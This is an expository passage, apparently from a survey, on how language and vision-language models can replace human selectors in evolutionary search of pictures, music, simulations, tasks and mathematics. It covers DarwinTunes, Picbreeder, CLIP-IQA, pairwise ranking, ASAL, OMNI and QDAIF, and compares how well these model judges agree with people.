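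The music improved all the same. The researchers played listeners 2,000 loops picked at random from the whole history and had them rate each one without knowing its generation. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. Measures of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity followed the same course. By generation 100, both were much higher than in control populations that had evolved without listeners.

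The researchers concluded that the music levelled off while eight-second loops of electronic tones could still improve and listeners still cared about improvement. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that they estimated the most appealing combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, and found that the loops had not reached it. They attributed the levelling off to offspring becoming too unlike their parents. As loops grew more complex, their appeal depended on parts that went well together, and mixing two loops could separate them. MacCallum gives the example of a child that inherits two basslines, or two tunes and no bassline. Mutation may also have damaged delicate combinations.

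The peak was estimated from only two qualities of the music, so it is uncertain how much room for improvement was left. But the explanation matters for any comparison of selectors, because a search can stall when good candidates don't pass on what made them good, however well the selector chooses. The team responded by changing how loops mate so that similar parts are paired, and kept the voting the same.

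Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues at Cardiff University evolved single-line melodies by popular vote and found that the melodies became more consonant but less complex over time.

### Whose taste the crowd had

Picbreeder let users with different tastes develop different lines of pictures. A person bored with alien faces could leave them to someone who was not, and a bad choice in one line did not damage the others. Top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, so about 63% of top-rated pictures had a parent that was not top-rated or had no parent at all. If the site had kept only its most popular pictures, it would have lost the starting points of many later favourites.

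Secretan and colleagues nevertheless defend promoting popular pictures on the front page, because the average picture had only 0.09 top-rated children, about a quarter as many as a top-rated picture had. But top-rated pictures also had about four times as many users branching from them, an average of 1.09 compared with 0.27 for pictures in general. The extra successes may therefore have come from extra attempts, so the figures don't show that a popular picture was a better place to start.

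Popular pictures could also become more popular because Picbreeder displayed each picture's average rating and put favourites on the front page, where they could collect more ratings. Three ratings were enough to enter the top-rated category, and pictures in it averaged only 4.4 ratings each, so a few early admirers could make a large difference. DarwinTunes avoided this by hiding other listeners' ratings.

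The crowd was also smaller than the number of accounts suggests. One person published more than 2,500 pictures, about a third of the total. The ten most productive users, roughly 2% of those registered, made over half of the top-rated pictures. The median active user influenced nobody else through branching. Most visitors only browsed, and the researchers doubted that the site had enough committed users to show what a large community could do.

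The participants were self-selected. Leroi thought DarwinTunes might sound like electronic dance music partly because of who visits such a site, and imagined "a whole lot of little ravers" doing the rating. Self-selection also directly affects Stanley's inference from Picbreeder. Woolley and Stanley note that people who arrived with a particular picture in mind often found the site frustrating. If many of them gave up, the archive mostly records what people found when they were happy to wander, and is little evidence of how people with a goal would have done had they stayed.

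## How a model takes the selector's place

Picbreeder needed hundreds of people to choose pictures, whereas a model can make all the choices without recruitment or breaks. Researchers can connect it to the search in several ways. It can score each picture, pick the better of two, measure how different two pictures are, admit or reject new entries to an archive, or work through a whole Picbreeder session as a user would. These arrangements differ widely in cost and in how much they leave for a person to decide.

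### A score from two opposite phrases

The cheapest judges use CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a direction in space. OpenAI trained the two networks on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture and its caption would point in nearly the same direction. CLIP doesn't write anything. It only measures how well a picture with vector x matches a phrase with vector t, using the cosine of the angle between them:

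s = x·t / (|x||t|).

This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The obvious way to judge a picture is by its similarity to "Good photo." Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, found that such scores matched people's ratings poorly. They blame the ambiguity of single phrases, since "a rich image" could be full of detail or could show wealth. Their method, CLIP-IQA, uses two opposite phrases, such as "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", and turns the two similarities into a preference between 0 and 1:

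preference = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)).

If a picture has a similarity of 0.26 with the good phrase and 0.24 with the bad one, the formula as printed gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.02)), or 0.505, which is almost a tie. CLIP's similarities tend to be this close together, so CLIP multiplies them by a factor learned in training, about 100, before comparing phrases. The similarities then become 26 and 24, and the preference is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88.

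Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't show this multiplier, but scores from the method make little sense without one. Krol and McCormack, in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, report a CLIP-IQA score of 0.86 for a line drawing. To score that high without a multiplier, the drawing would have to match one phrase almost perfectly and be nearly the exact opposite of the other. With a multiplier of 100, the two similarities only need to differ by 0.018. Krol and McCormack considered that drawing bad, and one they considered good scored 0.84. If the multiplier was 100, the bad drawing scored higher because the gap between its similarities was larger by less than 0.002.

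The person's main job here is to write the two phrases, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that scores based on "Good photo." and "Bad photo." had a correlation of 0.695 with people's ratings on one standard collection of photographs, but only 0.116 when the template was "A photo of good." But an artist who worked with Krol and McCormack bred drawings using "insect-like form" and "not insect-like form", and saw little difference from "good design" and "bad design".

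In return, the method is fast, scoring 100 drawings in under a second on a single graphics card. The population therefore no longer has to fit on a screen. The method also removes the shifting scale that made people's old scores misleading, because a picture gets the same score whatever else is in its batch.

### Choosing between two pictures

Krol and McCormack also tried a model that returns text, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Given two drawings and the artist's written instructions, it returned a one-sentence description of each drawing, a one-sentence reason, and a digit for the winner or for a draw. Without the option of a draw, the model could get stuck in endless reasoning about evenly matched pairs. Asking for the descriptions and the reason before the digit brought its ranking closer to the artist's.

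A breeding program needs to turn these results into a ranking, which takes some care because A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each candidate a strength a and assumes that

P(i beats j) = aᵢ / (aᵢ + aⱼ).

A drawing with strength 3 should therefore beat a drawing with strength 1 three times out of four. The program finds the strengths that make the actual results most probable and ranks the candidates by them. If candidates have met different opponents, a win against a strong one counts for more.

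Krol and McCormack suggest Bradley–Terry for future work. They used Glicko, a system that the statistician Mark Glickman devised for rating chess players. Each candidate has a rating r and a rating deviation RD, which measures how uncertain the rating is. The expected result of i against j, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400)), where g = 1/√(1 + 3q²RDⱼ²/π²) and q = ln(10)/400.

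The factor g is 1 when the opponent's rating is certain, and shrinks as the uncertainty grows. A candidate rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76 if the opponent's rating is certain, but only 0.68 if the opponent is a newcomer with the usual starting deviation of 350. A candidate's rating rises if it does better than expected and falls if it does worse, and it changes more when that rating is uncertain. One mistaken verdict has a limited effect, because each rating depends on many comparisons.

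The drawback of pairwise judging is the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 verdicts. For 100 drawings that is 4,950 verdicts, which took about 16 minutes on the card that ran CLIP-IQA in under a second. At the same speed, a population of 1,000 would need 499,500 verdicts and about 27 hours. The artist bred drawings with a default population of 26, which needs 325 verdicts, or about a minute per generation.

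The program can save time by comparing only some of the pairs. Its ranking agreed with the artist's almost as well when it compared half the pairs as when it compared all of them, but the agreement began to decline when it compared only a tenth. The artist had made 1,500 comparisons to rank the same 100 drawings.

Pairwise judging spares the person tedious comparisons, but large populations still take a lot of computation. It also leaves more to the person than CLIP-IQA does. The artist wrote the instructions and could set the strength of mutation and how many of the best drawings survived unchanged. The two methods agreed about equally well with the artist's ranking, but the artist preferred the pairwise one because the drawings seemed to follow the instructions. One prompt, for example, led to drawings that resembled butterflies. But very specific instructions did not generally help, and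 a prompt asking for the judgment of an experienced art critic worked better than prompts naming an insect, a bird or a tree. Krol and McCormack also mention a 2025 London exhibition by Latham, Todd and Banarse, who let Google's Gemini make all such aesthetic decisions.

### Distance as a measure of novelty

CLIP can also compare pictures with each other, so a search can reward novelty without anyone describing what to look for. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) use CLIP to search for artificial-life simulations, computer worlds in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. Their method, ASAL, runs a simulation, draws its state as a picture and passes the picture to CLIP. Let v(θ, T) be the vector for the picture at step T of a simulation with settings θ, let u(p) be the vector for a phrase p, and let a dot stand for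 the similarity between two vectors.

To find a simulation that matches a description, ASAL looks for the settings θ that maximise

the average over T of v(θ, T) · u(p_T),

where p_T is the phrase for step T. One phrase can describe the final state, or several can describe a sequence of events. With the sequence "one cell", "two cells", the search found rules under which a cell copies itself.

To find a simulation that keeps producing new things, ASAL minimises

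the average over T of max_{T′<T} v(θ, T) · v(θ, T′).

The maximum is the similarity between the current picture and the earlier picture most like it. A simulation that alternates between two very different states scores badly, because each state has already appeared.

For coverage, ASAL looks for a whole set of simulations and minimises

the average over θ and T of max_{θ′≠θ} v(θ, T) · v(θ′, T),

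so that each member of the set looks as different as possible from the one most like it.

Kumar and colleagues tested the search for lasting novelty on worlds like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A cell can have zero to eight living neighbours, and for each number the rules must specify whether a dead cell comes to life and whether a living one survives. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible worlds, few enough to score them all. The Game of Life, long admired for its variety, came in the top 5%. This is encouraging but not very precise, because the top 5% contains about 13,000 worlds.

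The search for coverage used two other kinds of simulation. In Boids, which imitates flocking birds, it rediscovered flocking and found snaking and circling movements. In Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life, it found many new forms that looked like cells and bacteria under a microscope. When the researchers measured distance by comparing pixels instead of CLIP vectors, the results were visibly less varied.

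A person still chooses the kind of world, how to draw it and, when the search has a target, the phrases that describe it. ASAL can compare each new picture with every earlier one, which human memory does not allow. However, the method assumes that pictures far apart in CLIP's space will also seem new and worthwhile to people. Kumar and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to the similarity between such models' representations and human ones.

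### A second model writes the next target

The search for a target ends once a simulation matches the phrase. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) extends the search by having a second model write the next phrase. In this method, ASAL++, a person supplies a starting phrase such as "a caterpillar", and ASAL finds a Lenia simulation to match. Gemma-3, a small Google model, then receives a video of the result and proposes a new target, with instructions to be bold and lead towards lifelike behaviour. ASAL searches again from the settings it has just found, and CLIP still selects simulations by how well they match the new target.

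The researchers tried two versions. In one, each simulation had to match only the newest phrase, and the simulations often looked completely different from one round to the next. In the other, each simulation had to match all the phrases so far in order, which gave more coherent histories but also led to repetition. In a run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

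They ran each version from nine starting phrases for eight rounds. They measured novelty within a simulation as 1 minus each frame's highest similarity to an earlier frame. With only the newest phrase as target, the score rose by an average of 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first round and the last. With the full list, it rose by 0.002 ± 0.004, which is no clear change. The two versions' average scores, 0.052 and 0.049, are too close to tell them apart. The rise with only the newest phrase is also weak evidence that the new phrases helped, because the last simulation came after eight times as much searching as the first.

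ASAL++ removes the need for a person to think of each new goal, and could detect a promising stepping stone that a fixed list of goals would miss. But the goals now depend on the second model's tendencies. Gemma-3 favoured biological language so strongly that it followed "a pepperoni pizza" with "pulsating bioluminescence". The method also takes a lot of computation, because each new phrase starts another 2,000 optimisation steps, and every step requires simulations.

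### Deciding what is worth learning

In other systems, a language model controls what a learning program practises. A program that can learn many tasks may spend its training on trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. A common remedy is to choose tasks by learning progress, which is how fast the program's success rate is changing, but the program can also make plenty of progress on trivial variations.

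*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model to filter out such tasks. The model receives a description of the environment, a list of tasks that the program already does well, and a list of other tasks. It labels each task in the second list as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001, so the program practises a boring task about once for every thousand times it practises an interesting one with the same learning progress.

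One test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a given number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the program could never complete. Another test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, such as fetching a ball and then opening a door. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned when its success rate reached 20%.

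| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned in Crafter | Interesting tasks learned in Crafter | Tasks learned in BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and the model's verdict | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The program with the language model also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it rarely practised them, presumably because a program that can collect one piece of wood can collect several. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the model with a judge that always identified the interesting tasks correctly. The program did hardly any better, so the model had made few mistakes that hurt performance.

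These results show that a language model can recognise repeated tasks, including ones that have only been reworded, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". They are weaker evidence of whether it can recognise a worthwhile task, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks counted as interesting. A third test used a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 invented tasks and wrote code to check whether the program had completed them. The program learned more tasks this way than it did with random ones.

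*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this to tasks that also need new surroundings. Each cycle starts with a random task from the archive and those most similar to it. From these, a language model proposes a new task in plain English, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. It then writes the code for the bridge, the physics and the reward. The model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly new. The system discards tasks that aren't, and a simulated robot tries to learn the rest. Tasks the robot learns go into the archive, as do those it repeatedly fails, to show the model what is still too hard.

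The model cannot read the whole archive when it proposes a task, and the second check makes up for this. The researchers compare the process to a scientist who gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected only one. To save time, the researchers assumed in longer runs that every task succeeded. The tasks in those runs were significantly more varied than in versions without an archive or without any check for interest, but each version had only three runs. The version without the check also omitted the request for interesting tasks from the model's instructions, so the experiment can't show how much the check itself contributed.

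Faldor and colleagues also counted how many tasks were learnable, solved and interesting, and this count kept rising throughout their runs. But a language model judged which tasks were interesting, so the count is partly the system's evaluation of its own work.

People still choose the simulator, the robot, the instructions and a few starting tasks. The check takes only one more model query, far less work than training a robot. With it, no one has to remember everything in a growing archive, but it depends on retrieving the right neighbours.

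Newer systems use a similar check in other fields. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a search that invents tests for language models. A model compares each new group of tests with the three most similar groups in the archive, reasons briefly, and answers yes or no on whether the new group is interestingly new. *QD-Rec* (2026) applies this kind of novelty check to recommendations. Its archive kept growing, but the archive's variety, measured by the average distance between entries, changed little after about 100 evaluations. This is probably because a new entry only has to differ from its neighbours, so it can pass by filling a gap in a region the archive already covers.

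*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) notes that most systems for exploring mathematics rely on a single measure of interest, such as a language model's verdict or the length of a proof relative to its statement. If a theorem is well known, the model's verdict may reflect the theorem's fame rather than an assessment of the result.

### Scoring quality and assigning the niche

Quality-diversity search needs a way to measure performance and assign niches, but there was no good formula for a short story's quality or for how tragic its ending is. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge both.

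The QDAIF method follows MAP-Elites, except that a language model writes each new text, using one from the archive as an example. A model then answers whether the new text is a good story about a spy and a politician, and the quality score is based on the probability it gives to "yes" compared with "no". Its answer to a similar question, whether the ending is happy or tragic, determines the story's niche. The niches are narrower near the two extremes because equal steps in the model's probabilities did not correspond to equal changes in the text.

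The researchers ran QDAIF for 2,000 steps on opinions about eating vegetables and on stories with different genres and endings, then added up the best quality score in each niche. By this measure, QDAIF clearly beat every alternative, including a search for quality alone and repeated requests with the same three examples. When the researchers and their colleagues judged the texts without knowing which method had produced them, QDAIF scored only slightly higher than those repeated requests, 0.772 against 0.767. They also gave QDAIF's texts a slightly lower average rating for quality, 3.90 against 4.13.

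In a later experiment, GPT-4 wrote and judged poems in five genres and five tones, scoring each from 1 to 10. The top scores in the 25 niches added up to 130 with QDAIF, compared with 76 when 200 poems were written without any search. Some niches, including ones for limericks, stayed empty until the instructions named the genre and tone to aim for.

The model answers one question about each new text's quality and one about each feature, so the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of texts rather than to its square. With QDAIF, nobody has to express a quality such as tragedy as a formula. People still choose the features and may leave out something that matters. When the feature was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and said little about how the two characters dealt with each other.

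A model can also propose the features themselves. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model writes three functions in a single pass to score a robot's movements. It also suggests which moment of a movement to measure and what to record then, and the search tries these suggestions in turn. Ordinary code can then do the repeated scoring, which takes much less computation than asking a model about every candidate. Choosing the features is the hard part, because a feature that looks relevant to the task may still do little to push the robot towards new and useful movements.

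### Agents that use Picbreeder

Earle and colleagues had models do everything a Picbreeder user does. Ten agents worked in parallel on a shared archive. An agent began each session by choosing between a random population and a sample of 100 pictures from the archive. The sample imitated Picbreeder's front page, with 20 pictures from each of five groups. People using Picbreeder had at first seen only eight from each group, but could click to see more.

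The agent then chose parents and set the strength of mutation, as a human user would. It could also switch colour on or off and limit mutation to colour or to shape. After 20 generations, it chose a picture to publish and gave it a title. Once the archive held 100 pictures, a new copy of the model, with no memory of earlier sessions, rated a sample of pictures on a scale of 1 to 5 after every five publications. The agents wrote a sentence or two to explain each decision. These explanations helped the researchers spot mistakes, such as an agent mixing up the positions of two pictures, but they may not reflect what produced the choice.

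The researchers set up the website's rules and controls, described them to the agents, and let the agents choose for themselves what to breed. They gave the agents no formula for novelty or quality. In some runs, they also began an agent's instructions with one of up to 1,000 personality descriptions written by a language model.

Using a model to select pictures takes a lot of computation. At 20 generations per session, 2,000 publications take about 40,000 rounds of selection, and a model has to look at 15 pictures in each round. But it removes Picbreeder's dependence on finding enough committed users, and it lets researchers rerun the same community with one condition changed. The researchers still thought human users had built a more varied and evocative archive.

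The agents didn't get tired, but at first, when they could publish whenever they liked, they did so quickly and ended the session. Earle and colleagues therefore fixed each session at 20 generations, just below the average for Picbreeder's human users.

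## How far model judges agree with the people they replace

Sims suggested learning a selector from users' recorded choices. Researchers tried this within a few years and mostly failed. Current model judges can sort good work from bad roughly as people would, but they are much less reliable at picking the very best candidates, which matter most when a search breeds only from them.

### Networks trained on a few people's choices

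Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, collected pictures that users had scored while breeding them with a program like Sims's. They trained neural networks of five designs to predict the scores from the pictures, hoping to breed similar pictures without the user. Machado, Romero and Manaris report in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* that the best network had an error of 0.20 on pictures outside its training set. Random scores in the same proportions as the users' scores had an error of 0.24, so the best network's error was only about a sixth lower.

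Machado and colleagues blame the training data, because users' scores are inconsistent and the pictures from a few sessions can't represent everything the program could draw. They add that a network that predicted the scores perfectly would probably lead the search back to the kinds of picture the user had already bred.

Their own method doesn't use scores. They trained a network to distinguish 3,322 images of works by well-known painters from pictures made by their program, then bred pictures that the network misclassified as paintings. They added these to the program's pictures, retrained the network and repeated the process. Every training picture has a clear correct label, but the network can classify a new picture as a painting just because it differs from the program's earlier pictures, whether or not it is any good.

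John Biles had a similar disappointment with music. His program GenJam improvises jazz solos from a population of 64 one-bar melodies and another of 48 four-bar phrases. As Biles explains in *Life with GenJam*, a human mentor listens and types "g" for good or "b" for bad, which raises or lowers the scores of the current bar and phrase by one. In *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) trained a network on populations that mentors had scored, so that it could share the work. The attempt failed, and they ended the paper by discussing why.

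Mentors' scores may be hard for a network to predict, because a 30 from one mentor may mean the same as a 1 from another. Some mentors typed a letter on every beat, some once a bar, and some only once every several bars. Biles found that all these styles tended to work for breeding, because selection only needs the better melodies to score higher, whether by one point or by thirty.

The same bar also sounds different in different places, because GenJam chooses the notes to fit the chord being played. In a later tutorial, *Evolutionary Music* (2004), Biles writes that neural-network scoring neglects context, seldom works and seldom generalises. A student project, *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017), repeated the attempt with recurrent networks, which process a melody in sequence. It reports that these networks could fill the mentor's role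 but still had many weaknesses.

The networks of the 1990s had to learn about pictures or music from a few people's scores. *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning* (2020) describes starting instead with a large network already trained to classify images, which can find evolved pictures that look alike. Judges such as CLIP don't even need examples of the user's choices.

### A hundred line drawings

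Krol and McCormack tested how well model judges agree with one professional artist. The artist's program imitates a drawing machine driven by swinging pendulums and has 17 adjustable settings. The test set contained 100 of the program's drawings. Some were made with random settings, but these often give poor results, so others were picked by hand. The artist made 1,500 comparisons, about 30 for each drawing, to produce the ranking that the judges had to match.

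The table gives the rank correlation between each judge and the artist, which is 1 if they put the drawings in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It also shows how many drawings were in both the judge's top group and the artist's. Krol and McCormack divide this number by the number of drawings in at least one of the two groups, so their figure of 0.29 for the top 20 means that nine drawings were in both.

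| Judge | Rank correlation | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (average) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Best of four complexity formulas | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.79 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL, verdict only | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL, descriptions and reason first | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL, version trained for longer reasoning | 0.76 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

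Both kinds of model judge agreed with the artist far better than the older formulas did, which measure how complex a drawing is. But no model judge put any of the artist's five favourites in its own top five. CLIP-IQA and the best version of Qwen3-VL each had only one of the artist's top ten drawings in their own top ten, which is what a random order would average.

A judge's ranking can correlate highly with the artist's even when the two agree poorly on the best drawings. A judge that always ranked the better 50 drawings above the worse 50, but ordered each half at random, would have an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the artist. On average, the two would have 0.5 drawings in common in their top fives, two in their top tens and eight in their top 20s. The real judges' results look much like this. They may have recognised the messy drawings but been poor at predicting which of the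 others the artist liked best.

Part of the disagreement may come from the artist, who might choose a different top five if they ranked the same drawings again a month later. The test includes only one ranking by the artist, so it can't measure how much their choices vary. It also covers only one artist and one drawing program.

### When only the top reproduces

Suppose a program ranks 100 drawings and breeds from the best ten. The order of the other 90 has no effect on the next generation, but it largely determines the rank correlation between the judge and a person. A judge could put those 90 in the same order as a person would and still choose the wrong drawings to breed from.

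Many programs select less strictly. By default, Krol and McCormack's program picks each parent by drawing two or three candidates at random from a population of 26 and taking the one the judge ranks highest. When it draws three, nearly nine in ten parents come from the better half of the population. A judge that can only tell good drawings from bad ones would therefore help a great deal at first, but once the bad ones are gone, its choices among the fairly good drawings that remain would be no better than chance.

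When the artist bred drawings with Qwen3-VL as the judge, it found several designs that could be useful artistically, but after several generations the drawings often became too dark and dense. Instructions to avoid dense drawings did not fully fix this. Random choices by the model would not explain such a consistent direction. Either the model favoured dark drawings, or mutation and crossover kept producing them and the model did not reject them.

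The artist also felt that the model didn't capture what particular words meant when applied to these drawings. Krol and McCormack conclude that both kinds of judge need to be adapted to the individual artist, preferably from a few examples.

### Interesting problems and interesting theorems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with college-level mathematics and 12 language models to rate how interesting and how difficult they found competition problems, on a scale from 0 to 100. The squared correlation between a model's average interest ratings and the people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Between two halves of the human group it was 0.72, so the best models matched people's average ratings about as well as another group of people would. However, there were only 18 problems, and one was "What is 28 + 13?", so some of the agreement may come from obvious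 differences in how interesting the problems were.

The models were worse at reproducing how much people disagree. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points the ratings of a problem would have to move, on average, for one set to match another. The difference was 9.5 points between two halves of the people, and 12.4 to 21.9 points between a single model and the people. Mistral 7B, a small and much weaker model, came closest to the people, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest, so being better at solving problems evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will rate them as people do.

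Combining the ratings of a few well-chosen models lowered the figure to about 9, but adding more models tended to make it worse. This result matters for replacing a crowd, because Picbreeder benefited from users who wanted different things.

Models' ratings of how interesting a problem was also correlated more strongly with their ratings of its difficulty than people's did. The squared correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.47 for individual people and was 0.9 or more for the models trained to reason at length. A search guided by such a model might produce harder and harder problems without making them more interesting to people.

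Silvère Gangloff's study, *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used choices that mathematicians had already made about theorems in Mathlib, a large shared library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, curators put some on lists such as "100 theorems", and some have names. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. For comparison, Gangloff trained a simple statistical model on measurable features, such as the lengths of the statement, the proof, and the chain of earlier results the proof depends on.

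The table shows how often each method gave a higher rating to a theorem that mathematicians had singled out than to one they had not, within the same branch of mathematics. Guessing would score 0.5.

| How mathematicians singled it out | Language model, shown the statement | Measurable features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as a main result | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Put on a curated list | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
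| Gave it a name | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

When the model was also given the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on curated lists to information the model had about which results mathematicians teach and survey as landmarks. That information helps with existing mathematics, but it doesn't exist for a newly discovered theorem.

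In an evolutionary search, the judge needs a different skill because it must usually choose between close variants produced by mutation. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 singled-out results, for example by weakening them or restricting them to a special case. With trivial variants left out, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. Ranking by the measurable features put the original first in 62%, mostly because one feature was how predictable the statement was from the text before it, which people had written to lead up to the original. Without that feature, the ranking was only a little better than chance.

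Gangloff found that tastes in mathematics are largely shared. One common set of weights for the features kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to main results, lists or names. Individual authors had small but stable preferences. If this holds more widely, replacing many people with one judge may lose less in mathematics than in pictures. However, this analysis cannot detect differences in taste that the features don't measure.

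The judges in this study date from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 may agree more closely with people, but Mishra and colleagues' results give a reason not to assume that more capable models will.

### From theorems to research

Theorems are easier to study than research ideas because the result, its proof and what it builds on are all written down, while an idea for a project has no such record until someone carries it out. Some research agents nevertheless let a language model judge their ideas. Gangloff notes that these systems rely on the model's judgment of what is interesting without checking it against what people select.

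Gangloff's closest test to judging research used about 20,000 mathematics papers. Of two results from the same paper, the judge rated the one stated in the introduction higher 67% of the time. It probably wasn't relying on memory of the papers, because it did slightly better on those that appeared after its release. When predicting which results later papers would cite, the judge was right 59% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a prediction based on the type of result and whether it was in the introduction. The judge's ratings may therefore partly reflect what authors want to emphasise, but they are a weak guide to what other researchers will use.

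In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues tested measures of interest by using them in a search. Their program starts with a few definitions, such as zero and equality, and builds new definitions and conjectures from them. A formula for interest determines which ones it develops further. The researchers scored each formula by how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number-theory textbook the program rediscovered in 60 seconds.

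GPT-4o first wrote 64 formulas. Starting from basic arithmetic, the program rediscovered an average of 6.5 textbook items with these formulas and 4.4 when it chose at random. With a simple rule that favoured concepts built in few steps, it rediscovered 8.6. GPT-4o's formulas tended to reward long constructions and many connections, which gave high scores to irrelevant early concepts.

The researchers then evolved the formulas, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini to write new versions of the most successful ones. Searches using the best evolved formulas found between 22 and 24 items on average, so feedback from the search helped far more than a plausible first guess. Even these formulas overrated equality and filled the theory with redundant statements. The test also measured only the rediscovery of textbook mathematics, and finding new mathematics might require a different formula. GPT-4o, which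 was asked for a general rule, might have done better judging each concept itself.

### Learning what people see as different

A model judge can also learn from people what counts as a difference, instead of what counts as good. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use such judgements to define the niches in a quality-diversity search. Their method, QDHF, shows a person three candidates and asks which of the second and third is more like the first. It places every candidate on a map, usually with two dimensions, and adjusts the map to fit the answers. If the person says that the second is closer, the method reduces

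max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the candidates' positions on the map, D is the distance between two positions and m is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears once the third candidate is further from the first than the second is, by at least m. Regions of the map then serve as the search's niches. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method.

Ding and colleagues first replaced the person with a program that was given the right answers. In one task, the search had to find ways for a ten-jointed robot arm to reach as many places as possible, and two solutions counted as similar if the hand ended up in nearby places. With 1,000 answers from the program, the search scored 72.5 out of 100 for quality and coverage, nearly as good as the 74.8 it achieved when given the hand's position directly. In a maze task, 200 answers were enough to come similarly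 close. These scores count everything the search found along the way. The candidates it kept at the end of the robot-arm task scored only 56.4, so the learned map was an imperfect guide to what to keep.

Timing mattered as much as the number of answers. The method scored 72.5 when it collected the 1,000 answers in four rounds, updating the map as the search found new candidates. It scored 54.5 when it collected them all at the start, using random candidates. The four-round version also tolerated some mistakes. Reversing 5% of the answers made almost no difference, while reversing 20% reduced the score to 62.6.

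Pictures needed many more labels. To search with the image generator Stable Diffusion, QDHF used 10,000 judgements for its map, all from DreamSim, a model that predicts which pictures people will find similar. DreamSim had learned from about 20,000 sets of three pictures labelled by people. In a blind comparison with pictures selected only for matching the prompt, people judged QDHF's pictures more varied in 67% of responses and the others more varied in 25%. They also preferred QDHF's pictures, by 58% to 32%.

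DreamSim also made mistakes, and did not seem to detect some differences between cityscapes. For pictures of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people found QDHF's set more varied, but more than half preferred the other set.

A 20-generation session takes 400 judgements, so 1,000 answers would take two and a half sessions and 20,000 would take 50. The larger number is more manageable if many people share the work and researchers reuse the resulting model for other prompts. But these figures are for learning similarity. In the picture experiment, CLIP still scored quality by how well each picture matched the prompt. People probably agree more about which pictures look alike than about which are good, so learning one artist's taste could take more labels than these experiments suggest.

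### What a fixed test leaves out

In a search, a judge rates candidates that its own earlier choices helped to produce, and a test set assembled beforehand may contain nothing like them. This mattered in the robot-arm experiment, where judgements about random candidates were a poor guide to the better ones that came later. Krol and McCormack measured a correlation of 0.80 on a fixed set of drawings, but that figure did not predict the dark, dense designs that appeared after several generations.

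A single agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between a lighter and a darker drawing, and picks each half the time. Two judges each agree with the person in 90% of cases. The first errs equally in both directions, so it picks the darker drawing 50% of the time and its errors tend to cancel out. The second always errs towards the darker drawing, so it picks that one 60% of the time. After 1,000 choices, the second judge has moved the search an average of 200 steps towards darker drawings, compared with zero for the first.

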